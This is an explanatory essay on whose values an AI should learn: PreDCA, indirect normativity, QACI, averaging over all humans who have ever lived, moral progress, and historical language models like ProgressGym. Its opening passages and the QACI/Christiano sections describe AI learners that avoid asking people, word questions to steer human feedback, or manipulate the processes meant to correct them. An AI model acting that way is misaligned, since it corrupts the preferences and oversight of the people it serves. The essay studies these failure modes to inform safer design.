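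When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking. Its goal until it asked was half banking and half medicine, and taking the money scored 4.9 by that goal but −0.1 by the correct one. The counterfactual learner fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9 by the correct goal. When the parents' answers were independent and equally likely, the ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer. It expected to score 5.2 but averaged 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual learner. The first result is more worrying for value learning, because an AI that suspects people's real wishes are hard to satisfy might prefer never to find out what they are.

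The mother's answer was easy to define here because the researchers had programmed the mother. In the real world, designers would have to settle much more beforehand, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one. Armstrong's group also expects that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious problem for a no-AI baseline, because a designer who has described the world without AI wrongly would want people to be able to correct the description later, but any way of correcting it would give the AI something to manipulate.

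Asking people about their values can also influence their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains AI on people's judgments of which behaviour is better. The researchers wanted people's answers to fit the assumptions a learning algorithm makes about how people choose. In one experiment, changing only the wording of the question shifted answers towards whichever assumptions the researchers were targeting, though the size of the effect varied. They recommend the technique because an algorithm can learn more from answers it interprets correctly. An AI that wrote its own questions could use the same technique to get answers that suited it.

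### People who came before the AI

A designer who can't describe the no-AI world could instead choose real people and take their values from before the AI existed. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) uses causal order to do this. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) renames it Physicalist Superimitation and describes it as hypothesized, so it is not a finished method.

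The AI treats human minds as programs. It starts from its beliefs about the whole world, including which programs are running in it, and then takes three steps.

1. It looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently.
2. It classifies the precursors and keeps only the human ones, or only the person using it.
3. It infers what those people want from their behaviour before it existed, and acts on that.

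In the third step, the AI favours goals that are simple and that the person pursued well. It gives each goal a score of 2⁻ᴷ / *P*, and the goal's probability is proportional to that score. *K* is the number of bits in the shortest description of the goal, and *P* is the chance that random behaviour would have served the goal at least as well as the person's did. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella on most wet days. The goal of staying dry takes 10 bits to describe, and one random pattern of behaviour in a thousand would have kept her at least as dry, so it scores about 0.98. The goal of doing exactly what she did takes 40 bits, and one random pattern in a billion would have matched it, so it scores about 0.0009. The AI concludes that her goal is about a thousand times as likely to be staying dry as doing exactly what she did.

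The AI may abandon that conclusion as it gathers more evidence. She sometimes forgets her umbrella, so her actions fit the goal of staying dry imperfectly, but they always fit the goal of behaving exactly as she does. As the AI observes more of her actions, the chance of matching them all at random keeps shrinking, while the description of this second goal never needs to be longer than a complete description of her brain. With enough observations, the AI might conclude that her goal is to behave exactly as she behaves, which would be useless as a guide to what she wants from the AI.

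The first step uses only causal order, so it selects far too many agents and can also exclude some living people. The engineer who starts the AI is a precursor, but so are her cat, which could have bitten through the power cable, and any aliens who could have invaded Earth in time. Most people who have ever lived may also qualify, since the engineer would not exist if a farmer in 1500 had married someone else. A baby born on the morning of the launch probably doesn't qualify, because nothing it could do would stop the engineer.

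Kosoy has suggested narrowing the selection to the user, whom the AI could recognise as the precursor in closest contact with it. The user sees what the AI does almost at once, while its effects reach other people later, if at all. This gives a clearer answer, but it limits the reference population to whoever is using the AI. A designer who wants to include all of humanity has to return to the broader selection and find another way to exclude non-human precursors such as a cat.

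The AI might also wrongly conclude that it is running inside a simulation, because this could seem to explain its evidence more simply. Whoever ran that simulation would then count as a precursor, and the AI might serve them instead of humanity. PreDCA therefore has the AI discard any hypothesis in which some precursors are clearly not humans, animals or earlier AIs. This requires a reliable way to classify minds, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for building one when she set out the proposal.

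Causal order protects people's values only from the AI that uses it. Other AI systems may already have changed the precursors' values by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and PreDCA would treat those changes as part of what its users want. PreDCA also has the main drawback of a snapshot, since what people learn after the launch counts only if their earlier values allow for it.

### A person defined by recorded data

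In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) proposed selecting one person by a record of their brain. He took the term "indirect normativity" from Bostrom, who uses it for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. Christiano didn't think his version adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

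*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* combines a mathematical model of one human brain with an environment where that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is the utility function the brain arrives at. The essay compares this function to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to calculate. Like that number, the function doesn't depend on anything the AI does. Persuading or kidnapping the real person would gain the AI nothing, because the definition refers to data that already exist.

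The data are brain scans, and a search through possible mathematical models selects one that explains them. This is the first step where the selection can go wrong, because a model could reproduce every scan and still differ from the person in ways the scans don't show, such as which of two promises they would break.

The modelled person then reflects in a small no-AI world with unlimited computing power. In replies to comments on the post *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano expected them to begin by making their surroundings pleasant and creating a community to work with, perhaps from copies of themselves. He acknowledged that the situation could change their values, because anyone who found a computer without limits would soon realise that they were hypothetical and might revise their view of how much hypothetical people matter. One commenter feared that the person might create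 an attractive companion and put off the question indefinitely. Another thought it far too hard for one person to keep their own values steady while organising a society that kept everyone else's steady.

The AI could also regain influence if the simulated people try to predict how it will respond to each possible goal before they choose one. Their choice would then depend on how the AI would respond, so it could settle on responses that lead them to choose an easy goal. One commenter saw this as a strong argument against the whole approach. Another answered that the simulated people should take no input from the AI and shouldn't run a copy of it. Christiano's version does let them simulate the AI, which could help them control it once they know how to simulate it safely.

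The AI would also have to act before it knew the result of centuries of reflection. Christiano answered that an AI that reasons as well as people do could already tell that someone who reflected for that long would probably oppose torture. A commenter tested this by imagining that the designers replace the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a code that identifies the scans without revealing them. The definition would still select the same person, since a long enough search would recover the scans. But an AI that couldn't break the code would learn nothing about that person from the definition, not even that they oppose torture. To behave well early on, it would have to rely on other knowledge about people.

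Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) uses two computer files instead of a brain scan. Before the AI exists, a person receives a question file, works for a set period, such as a day, and saves an answer file. The real question is a long string of random data, which lets the AI find where and when it appeared. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have put in the answer file if the question file had contained something else, such as a request to define a good goal for an AI. A day is too short to do that, but the person can write notes and a further question, which become the question file for another imagined run of the same day.

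This approach selects whoever was at the computer, with the values they had that day. Each run begins with the same rested person, so nobody has to spend centuries alone with an unlimited computer. But the person knows about earlier runs only from the notes, and a mistake in the notes can affect every later run. If someone made a backup of the random data, the AI might also locate the wrong file. If the person can consult a chatbot during the day, its advice may shape the answers, so the designers would have to disconnect the computer from the internet first.

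## Everyone who has ever lived

An AI could average the values of every human born before its launch, rather than take its values from one person or one generation. This average would give no generation a special place, and it seems presumptuous to base the AI's goal on the opinions of whichever generation happens to build it.

The historical average could be the AI's whole goal, or it could serve as an anchor. An anchored AI would mostly follow living people's values, but the average would pull it back as those values moved away.

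### How many of them are alive now

People who discuss the idea often assume that about one in 14 of everyone who has ever lived is alive today. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117 billion people had been born by 2022, when 8 billion were alive, or one in 14.7. The population has since grown to about 8.3 billion, while births have added only about half a billion to the total, so one in 14 is right for 2026.

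The estimate is rough, because more than 99% of the human past has no population data. PRB starts with two people in 190,000 BCE and assumes steady growth between a few estimated population sizes. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* applies two methods to an older set of figures that starts in 50,000 BCE and gets totals of about 93 billion and 140 billion. The living would then be one in 11 or one in 17 of everyone who has ever lived.

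PRB's table implies that 47% of all people ever born were born before the year 1, 70% before 1200 and 81% before 1650. Early populations were small, but they lasted a very long time and had much higher birth rates. PRB assumes 80 births a year per 1,000 people until the year 1, compared with 17 now.

Birth rates had to be that high because so many children died. PRB puts life expectancy at birth at about ten years for most of history, which would mean that most people died as children. If each birth counts equally, the AI needs values for billions of babies who never formed any. Yudkowsky's question about what an infant would want if it knew more would then apply to a large part of the reference population, and these infants never became adults whose values the AI could learn.

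The AI could count years lived instead of births. PRB's figures imply that humans have lived roughly two trillion years. The people now alive, at an average age of a little over 30, have lived about 260 billion of them, or 13%. Counting only people who reached 65 makes less difference. Scientific American reports an estimate that 5.5% to 9.5% of them are alive today. The living are a small minority by all these counts.

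### A vote the living cannot win

Suppose the AI is considering a policy whose support has grown over time. The shares in this example are invented, except the 7% for the living.

| Period | Share of all people | Support within the period | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant past | 60% | 10% | 6.0 points |
| Recent past | 33% | 40% | 13.2 points |
| Living people | 7% | 70% | 4.9 points |
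| Everyone | 100% | | 24.1% |

An AI that follows living people adopts the policy, which 70% of them support, but one that follows everyone who has ever lived rejects it, because only about 24% of that population is in favour. The living can't reverse this by persuading one another, since even unanimous support among them would raise overall support only to 26.2%. To win a majority, they would also need at least 46% of the dead to agree.

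If the all-time average is used as an anchor, the result depends on how much weight it gets. If living people's views get three-quarters of the weight and the all-time average gets a quarter, support is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 24.1, or about 58.5%, and the policy passes. It fails once the average gets more than about 44% of the weight. The designer can't get the weight from the argument about presumption, though the choice can decide whether the policy passes.

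The same arithmetic protects the AI's goal from manipulation. A propaganda campaign that won over every living opponent of the policy would move the all-time average by only 2.1 points, so neither a government nor a persuasive chatbot could gain much by changing opinion before the launch. But copied minds would defeat this protection almost as easily as they defeat equal shares for the living. If the copies doubled every day, they would outnumber everyone who has ever lived only about four days after they outnumbered the living.

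### What the living owe the dead

Burke called society a partnership among the living, the dead and those not yet born in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), because no single generation can achieve the partnership's aims. G. K. Chesterton put the point in terms of voting in "The Ethics of Elfland", a chapter of *Orthodoxy* (1908). He called tradition "the democracy of the dead" and argued that democrats, who don't let the accident of birth disqualify anyone, have no better reason to let the accident of death do so.

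Thomas Paine replied to Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791) that every generation must be free to act for itself, and that governing from beyond the grave is a form of tyranny. The law has taken a middle course. Courts enforce wills, but English common law long limited how far ahead a dead owner could control property, roughly to the lifetime of someone already alive plus 21 years. A superintelligence that gave the dead 93% of the weight would remove that kind of limit for all decisions, not just those about property.

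Philosophers have long disputed whether the dead can be owed anything. Epicurus held that death can't harm the dead, since they no longer exist. George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg replied in 1984 that the person harmed is the one who was alive. Suppose a woman spends her life building an orphanage and it burns down the day after her funeral. On their view, she was harmed while she was alive, because her main project was going to fail. Many people find this plausible, and it explains why breaking a promise made to a dying friend seems to wrong the friend.

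The reply supports much less than an average over all humans requires. The woman had a stake in her orphanage, her grave and perhaps her children's faith. She may also have believed that strangers born 300 years later should not be allowed to divorce. An AI can respect her wishes about her own projects without giving her a say in other people's marriages. Most of what the AI must decide concerns people she never knew.

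Burke and Chesterton don't support the average very well either. Burke's partnership includes people not yet born, whom the average leaves out, though they may come to outnumber the dead. Both men defended customs that had survived, and those customs already influence the living. If someone keeps the Sabbath because her ancestors did, a census of the living already includes their view. Counting the ancestors as well gives that view extra weight, and gives weight again to customs that their descendants gave up.

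### The worry that recent change is not improvement

The average values of a population drawn from many centuries depend less on current fashion. One generation's enthusiasm, whether for eugenics or a style of parenting, makes up a few percent of the total, and a later generation's opposite enthusiasm may cancel it. But averaging removes only errors that differ between periods. If nearly every society until recently believed that men should rule women, adding more societies to the average makes that belief look better established.

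The economist Robin Hanson has a deeper worry about recent values. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that humanity's success came from natural selection among cultures, which works only with enough variety and selection to keep pace with change. He compares this to driving, where a car leaves the road if the road bends faster than the driver can react. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease tested them often, and neighbours soon replaced any that adopted harmful customs.

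Hanson thinks these conditions no longer hold. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, peasant cultures have merged into national ones and then into a single global elite culture, and cultures rarely die because of peace and wealth. Meanwhile, people admire activists who push for large cultural changes that have little to do with survival. His clearest example of the result is low fertility, and he projects that population and innovation will eventually decline. Small religious groups that double every 20 years, such as the Amish, would then take over. There are about 400,000 Amish today, and 15 doublings over 300 years would bring them to about 13 billion.

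A group that is doubling now won't necessarily keep doubling for 300 years. One sceptic in the discussion *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that the Amish may change as they grow, and could adopt liberal values. But Hanson's general point about weaker selection doesn't depend on the Amish, and falling birth rates in many very different countries give it some support.

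Even if Hanson is right, "adaptive" doesn't mean "good". A culture can spread by conquering and enslaving its neighbours and keeping its women constantly pregnant. Hanson answers that lineages with maladaptive values disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. That is a reason to care about fertility, but not to adopt the rest of what a successful ancestor believed.

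The all-humans average would also be an odd remedy. Hanson suggests that rich societies are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, work, religion and self-control. Since about 73% of all people were born between 8000 BCE and 1650, when farming was spreading and then dominant, the average would favour the values of farmers. Customs that kept peasants alive when harvests failed might not help anyone in a world with a superintelligence. Weighting by time instead of by number of people would favour the values of foragers, because foraging was the only way of life for about 95% of our species' existence.

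### Whether the past should have a veto

Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000 and recoiling from interracial marriage, among other things. Some would have objected both to the end of slavery and to how it ended. They would have seen federal law imposing on every state what they regarded as a few white people's opinion about whether black people were persons. Yudkowsky asks whether "the past" should "have a veto over the future" when he discusses programmers who inspect an AI's plans before letting it act. The question applies more strongly to the all-humans average, where the dead can outvote the living on anything.

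He is also certain that something in a good future would horrify people today, because things will get better and people now won't recognise every improvement. Horror is therefore poor evidence of whether a future is good or bad, since people in 1800 would also have been horrified by a world that had gone wrong. But their reaction does show that they would have blocked changes that most people now regard as among the best in American history.

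The average would bring back many views that most living people reject. Slavery was normal in a great many societies for thousands of years. In many of them, fathers arranged marriages for girls in their early teens, and a husband who killed an unfaithful wife could expect leniency. People who like the idea because they value tradition might be surprised that Christians and Muslims together would be a minority. More than half of living people are Christians or Muslims, but nearly half of all people who have ever lived were born before either religion existed, and for centuries afterwards most people had never heard of either one.

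In its favour, the average includes slaves as well as their owners, and girls as well as their fathers, so it wouldn't simply restore the laws of the past, which the powerful wrote. But suppose a quarter of a society is enslaved and opposes slavery, while 80% of the free people support it. Support in the whole society is then 60%, which is lower than among the free but still a majority. A designer also can't assume that every slave opposed slavery as such, since some freed slaves in ancient Rome bought slaves of their own.

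Yudkowsky instead wants to extrapolate people's moral growth far enough to find out which ordinary practices of today they would come to regard as crimes. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Averaging in older moral views makes the AI's goal worse if those views have improved on the whole, but if they have only drifted, we have no more reason to think living people's views are right than those of people who have died.

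### Evidence for moral progress

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks there has been real moral progress and that it supports moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. According to a summary by Cofnas, another philosopher, Huemer argues that societies are converging on liberalism, which he defines broadly as recognising people's moral equality, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Illiberal views dominated most of history, and Huemer holds that neither natural selection nor culture can explain the shift away from them, but that people discovering moral truths would explain it.

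In *Testing Moral Progress* Hanson sets out what else should be true if humanity has been learning:

- Beliefs should change fastest when people get the most new information or do the most thinking. Change has been much faster lately, so a defender has to show that learning has sped up too.
- Learning should spread across the world, because people can learn more from everyone else than from their own reflection. It might then explain the world's average view, but not why nations differ so much at any one time.
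- There should be no steady trend. Suppose people are 60% sure that slavery is wrong and can foresee that the next century's evidence will make them 80% sure. They should then be 80% sure already, so a rational person's future changes of mind are unpredictable.

The point about trends is the least convincing, because it assumes ideal reasoners. People who give too little weight to new evidence, or who profit from ignoring it, may change their views slowly in one direction for centuries. The point about differences between nations is harder to answer. Censorship and poor schooling keep some people from hearing good arguments, but a defender would have to show that these account for most of the variation.

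Hanson prefers to explain the trend by wealth. Richer nations hold more liberal values, nations become more liberal as they grow richer, and a sudden jump in wealth brings a jump in those values. Yet within a nation, people with these values are no richer than others on average. Huemer finds it hard to see why evolution would have made people's values depend on their society's wealth, since nearly everyone who ever lived was poor. Hanson replies that other behaviour shows the same pattern and no one has explained it. For example, rich people save more than poor people in the same country, but rich countries don't save more than poor ones.

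Even if wealth can change people's values, that doesn't tell us whether the change is an improvement. A person with enough to eat may find it easier to notice a stranger's suffering, or to neglect an ageing aunt. But if Hanson is right that wealth is the cause, the all-humans average has a further problem, because most of the people in it formed their values in poverty. A villager who wants a grain thief hanged may be thinking of a village where a stolen sack means a child starves. If someone with a full refrigerator disagrees, the two are judging different situations, and the average of their answers suits neither.

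### Can anyone claim progress without assuming present values?

Any generation that looks back will find that views have moved towards its own. Schwitzgebel (2025) notes in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* that people who accept their own society's morality will almost by definition judge it closer to correct than earlier ones. An ancient Spartan would have judged modern societies by Spartan values and found them in decline.

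He imagines scoring a culture on 26 values, each from −1 to +1. On the Random Walk Theory the scores wander without direction, while on the Arc of History Theory they tend towards the correct ones. A random walk can easily look like progress. Suppose each score moves up or down by 0.1 at random every century, and ignore the limits of the scale. The typical distance between a culture's values *n* centuries ago and its values today is then √(26 × *n* × 0.01), which is about 1.6 for ten centuries ago, 1.1 for five and 0.5 for one. A historian who compared past values with today's would see them getting steadily closer over a thousand years, even though they changed at random.

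Schwitzgebel proposes a test that doesn't use the present as its standard. Researchers would survey values in many cultures over centuries or millennia and look for scores that cultures tend to move towards and stay near. If the correct score for racial equality were +0.8, cultures near it should tend to stay there, and a culture that began at −0.6 should gradually move towards it, with some setbacks. If values followed a random walk, there would be no such tendency and no lasting trend shared by many cultures. He outlines the test but doesn't carry it out, and he admits it would be hard to do well.

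A positive result would rule out the random walk, but it wouldn't establish progress. If wealth makes societies more liberal and most societies are growing richer, their scores will converge whether or not liberalism is correct. A claim of progress also needs evidence that the changes came from a process that tends to correct mistakes.

Arbital's criterion, which accepts changes that come from new facts, more arguments or better self-knowledge, is meant to do this. Much of the decline of slavery seems to meet it. Slavery's defenders commonly claimed that slaves were better off under a master, or that society would collapse without them, and both claims were false. Few people in any century would have said that someone should remain a slave when freedom would benefit them and leave nobody worse off.

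But some defenders of slavery cared about rank for its own sake. In 1860 William Harris, whom Mississippi sent to urge Georgia to secede, said his state would rather see all its white people dead than accept equality with black people. Stephen Hale, on a similar mission from Alabama, asked what Southerner could think of equality for black people without indignation and horror. Correcting their beliefs about the economy wouldn't have changed their minds. Better self-knowledge might have, if fear or resentment lay behind their belief in rank, but nobody can be sure.

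The change also took more than facts and arguments, since ending American slavery required a civil war. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, claims more generally that today's rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason". This doesn't refute Arbital's criterion, which concerns what people would think if they were better informed, because force or fashion can lead people to a view that good arguments would also have led them to. But a historical trend, however long, is weak evidence that the criterion has been met, so the AI would have to examine each change separately.

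The criterion isn't entirely neutral either, because it treats learning and argument as better guides than obedience. A medieval monk who objects that too much argument endangers faith might still accept the procedure, because he thinks his faith is true and so should expect a being who knew all the facts to confirm it. Someone who wants their beliefs protected from the facts could not accept it. The criterion is therefore a narrower assumption than present-day liberal values, and people from most periods could probably share it.

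It gives no answer for some other changes. Many people of the past would be appalled that adults now go years without seeing their second cousins, or that an insulted person calls a lawyer instead of defending their honour. They could grant that courts are fairer than duels and still think that modern people have become spineless. It also gives no answer about the right balance between pride and humility, or between honesty and tact. No new fact seems to show that people today have the balance right, and their views on these matters may be just the latest step in a random walk.

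The case for averaging over everyone who has ever lived is strongest for values like these, because the living can't claim to know better than the dead. Even so, if neither side can be shown to be wrong about how often cousins should meet, the living have the stronger claim to decide, because the decision affects their own family lives.

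## What surviving texts show about past values

To give the dead any weight, an AI would need evidence of what they valued, but most of them left none. About four-fifths of all people were born before 1650, when few people in most of the world could write. A present-day reader can learn what someone valued then only if somebody wrote it down, others kept or copied the page, a library scanned it, and the reader understands the words as the writer meant them. Each of these steps leaves out some kinds of people.

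### Who wrote and what lasted

The historian William Harris estimated in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that more than 90% of people in the Roman Empire could not read or write. Most of what the rest wrote is lost. Papyrus rots in a damp climate, so a book survived only if people kept copying it, and in western Europe after the fall of Rome the copyists were mostly monks. Epicurus filled about 300 scrolls, according to his ancient biographer, but only three letters, some sayings and fragments remain. About five million words by Augustine, a bishop, survive. A reader who judged by the volume of text would conclude that hardly anyone had cared about Epicurus's ideas, though his school lasted for more than 400 years.

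In England in 1913, about 99% of brides and grooms could sign the marriage register, and the law required publishers to send a copy of every new book to the British Museum. Many records of ordinary people were still lost. In 1940, German bombing burned about 60% of the British army's service records for soldiers of the First World War. Mass literacy was also limited to some parts of the world. The 1911 census of India, which had some 315 million people, found that about 11% of men and 1% of women could read and write. A scholar studying what people valued in 1913 therefore has abundant evidence from Surrey but almost none from the women of Bihar.

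Researchers can still interview villagers who are missing from digital records, but they can't interview Romans. If one Roman in ten could write, and 80% of that group accepted slavery, then between 8% and 98% of all Romans accepted it, because the views of the other nine in ten are unknown.

Officials sometimes wrote down the views of people who couldn't write. Around 1320 a bishop, Jacques Fournier, questioned villagers from Montaillou in the Pyrenees about heresy, and his scribes recorded what they thought about God, sex and their neighbours. Few other sources record the views of medieval peasants in such detail. But the records may misrepresent those views, because the villagers spoke Occitan, the scribes wrote in Latin, and Fournier could have the villagers burned at the stake.

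A computer can use only the documents that someone has scanned. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard's library supply 97.7% of them. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, record the words of servants and pickpockets, but they supply only 0.07% of the tokens, a fifth as much as debates in Parliament. To avoid garbled text, the researchers kept only the Harvard books that the scanning software had read well. This probably removed more cheap print than fine editions.

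Even a clean scan can mislead, because words change meaning. Jane Austen's Mr Collins means it as a compliment when he speaks of Lady Catherine's condescension, and for much of the eighteenth century "democracy" was usually a term of abuse. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues trace such changes with small models trained only on historical text, to keep out modern usage.

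### Peoples without writing

The people of Ice Age North America left no texts. Footprints at White Sands in New Mexico suggest they were there more than 20,000 years ago. About 12,800 years ago, at the Anzick site in Montana, someone buried a child of one or two with around a hundred stone and antler tools covered in red ochre. The tools had taken many hours to make, and the child could not have used them. The mourners may have grieved for this child in particular, or honoured an important family, or expected the child to need tools after death. The grave does not show which, and no grave could show what the mourners thought about marrying outsiders or disobeying an elder.

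Foragers of recent centuries offer some clues to the values of people who left no texts, but they differ enormously from one another. The Hadza of Tanzania share meat widely and have no chiefs, while several peoples of the Pacific Northwest, who lived by fishing and gathering, had hereditary nobles and kept slaves. Oral tradition may also reach back thousands of years. The Klamath of Oregon tell of a mountain's destruction that matches the eruption that formed Crater Lake about 7,700 years ago. But the moral of a story can change even when the event in it stays the same, since every teller adapts it to the children who are listening. An AI that included Ice Age Americans in its reference population would have to make up most of their values.

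### Counting words and measuring associations

The simplest way to measure values in a large collection of texts is to count words. A researcher lists words associated with a value, counts them in each decade's books or newspapers, and divides by the total number of words. Greenfield (2013) found that words associated with individualism, such as "self", had become more common over two centuries. Winkler (2022) counted words for strict and loose social norms in American newspapers since 1840, and found that norms loosened over the long run but newspapers' language became stricter when the local economy declined.

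A word can become more common in a collection of texts because the mix of genres has changed, even if no author writes differently. Suppose "analysis" appears ten times in every 10,000 words of science and once in every 10,000 words of fiction. If science grows from 10% of a library to 40%, the average count rises from 1.9 to 4.6. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds warned in 2015 that Google Books, a popular source for such studies, has this problem, because scientific writing takes up a growing share of its twentieth-century texts. It also holds roughly one copy of each book, so a forgotten tract counts as much as a bestseller. The same doubt applies to a 2021 finding by Scheffer and colleagues. They reported that words such as "determine" and "analysis" became more common after 1850 while "feel" and "hope" became rarer, and that the trend has reversed in recent decades.

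Word counts also don't show whether a writer approves of a value. A sermon praising obedience and an anarchist's attack on it both add to the count for "obedience".

Word embeddings capture more of the context. A program gives every word a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until words that appear near similar words have similar lists. Researchers then calculate the cosine between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had two, with "she" at (1, 0) and "he" at (0, 1). If "nurse" is (4, 1) in one decade's books, its cosine is 4/√17 ≈ 0.97 with "she" and 1/√17 ≈ 0.24 with "he", a gap of 0.73. If it is (3, 2) in a later decade's books, the gap is 0.28, so writers have come to associate nursing less with women.

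Garg and colleagues (2018) measured word associations in a century of text and compared them with the United States census. The associations closely tracked changes in who did which job. The adjectives most closely associated with Chinese surnames included "barbaric" around 1910 and "inhibited" around 1990. The census can confirm how many nurses were women, but it can't confirm what Americans thought of Chinese people because it didn't record attitudes. Van Loon and colleagues (2022) found that frequent words tend to have positive associations under this method, so a group may look better liked merely because people write about it more. The method also needs a large body of text from each period, which rules out most of history.

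Some researchers study what people chose to read or paint. Science News' *AI can measure our cultural history. But is it accurate?* describes work by Baumard's team, which concluded in 2022 that economic growth had led to more love stories. That fits Hanson's view that wealth changes what people care about. Another team built on a project in which 20 people labelled the emotions in roughly 80,000 paintings. Such sources reflect the tastes of people who read for pleasure or could pay a painter, few of whom were poor.

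### ProgressGym

A model trained on a period's writing can at least produce an answer to a new question, which counts and associations can't do. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a pair of models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first in *ProgressGym*. They wanted to keep AI from locking in today's moral errors and hoped it could learn from history how moral views improve.

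Their texts run from 1221 to 2022, fill 38 gigabytes, and are almost all in English. By the paper's counts, legal documents make up about 96% of the 1.8 million texts and more than two-thirds of the characters, so what the models learned about the later centuries came largely from lawyers and officials. The researchers also instructed Mistral-7B, a modern language model, to correct scanning errors, cut editors' notes, and translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. A model from 2023 therefore reworded much of the evidence before the researchers trained historical models on it. One sample dated 1269 is a work about Saint Francis in modern English that includes a transcriber's note about italics.

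Qiu and colleagues first traced broad trends. GPT-4 rated sample passages on religion, democracy, liberalism, expectation of progress and avoidance of uncertainty, and a statistical model learned to predict the ratings for the remaining texts. Ratings for religion peaked in the sixteenth century and fell steeply after the seventeenth. But the model's accuracy varied, and for religion in nineteenth-century texts it did slightly worse than assigning every passage the average rating. Even perfect predictions would only have reproduced GPT-4's ratings, which may not accurately reflect what a medieval passage expresses.

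The 18 historical models all began as Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained each model further on texts from a single century, then on about 3,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had picked because they seemed free of moral opinions and of any sign of their period. To measure a model's values, they asked it 5,104 questions, such as whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself, and condensed the answers into 19 scores. The cosine between two models' scores measures how similar their values are.

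With these models standing in for past humans, Qiu and colleagues set an AI three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, the AI learns from each century's model in turn and has to match its values. A perfect score is 8.
- In PG-Predict, it learns in the same way but scores more for resembling the models of later centuries. A perfect score is 45.
- In PG-Coevolve, influence runs both ways. At each step the researchers train the simulated humans on the next century's answers and on the AI's own, and score how closely they resemble the models of later centuries. A perfect score is again 45.

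Some of the AIs adopted each century's values, while others tried to forecast later values. A straight-line forecast extends the trend in the last two centuries' answers. If an answer scores −1 (rejected) with one century's model and +1 (preferred) with the next century's, the forecast is +3 (strongly preferred). A curved forecast uses answers from three centuries and predicts two centuries ahead. The table gives the best score for each approach.

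| Approach | PG-Follow (of 8) | PG-Predict (of 45) | PG-Coevolve (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 7.03 | 31.7 | 38.6 |
| Straight-line forecast | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Curved forecast | 6.75 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Forecasting hardly helped, even in the task that rewards it. The training method mattered much more. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, PG-Follow scores were all between 6.6 and 7.0. With RLHF they ranged from 0.6 to 6.8, and some runs left the model unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues ran these tests only on the smaller models and call the results exploratory.

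A PG-Follow score of 7.03 means an average similarity of 0.88. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even models of distant centuries gave similar answers to basic moral questions. Qiu and colleagues take this similarity across centuries as a sign that basic morality has changed little. An equally plausible explanation is that all the models began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on the modern web. Asked how God and the king are related, the thirteenth-century model answered in part, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". That sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a subject of Henry III. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

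PG-Predict also counts any resemblance to later centuries as progress. If values had only changed at random, as in Schwitzgebel's random walk, an AI could still get a perfect score by correctly guessing the next changes. An AI that extrapolates from old answers to a fixed questionnaire will also never produce a new idea. Qiu and colleagues regard this as a basic difficulty, since new concepts seem to have driven much of moral progress.

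### Models with a cut-off date

A historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the war that followed, and Broadstreet's *History LLMs* points out that a modern language model has the same limitation. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period prose didn't make its own prose match the period. After further training on such prose, the model's output fooled an automated judge but not human readers. The paper tentatively suggests that a model may need to be trained on period text from the start.

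In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed that psychologists use historical language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. Researchers could have such a model play imaginary members of a past society and run experiments on them. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the phrase "faux individuals" for these imaginary people.

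Several teams have since built such models. In 2025, Göttlich and colleagues made Ranke-4B, a family of models each trained on 80 billion tokens, with text cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on their own collection, with a cutoff of 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford made the largest, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Nearly all of this work is in English, but *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) has 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918.

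One way to test whether a cut-off holds is to measure the model's surprise at descriptions of later events. Surprise is calculated from the probability the model gives each word. A four-letter word given one chance in 16 has a surprise of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or 1 bit per letter. *Introducing talkie* reports this measure for nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rises after the cut-off, most clearly for the 1950s. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues measured an average of 1.24 bits per letter for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such rise across the twentieth century.

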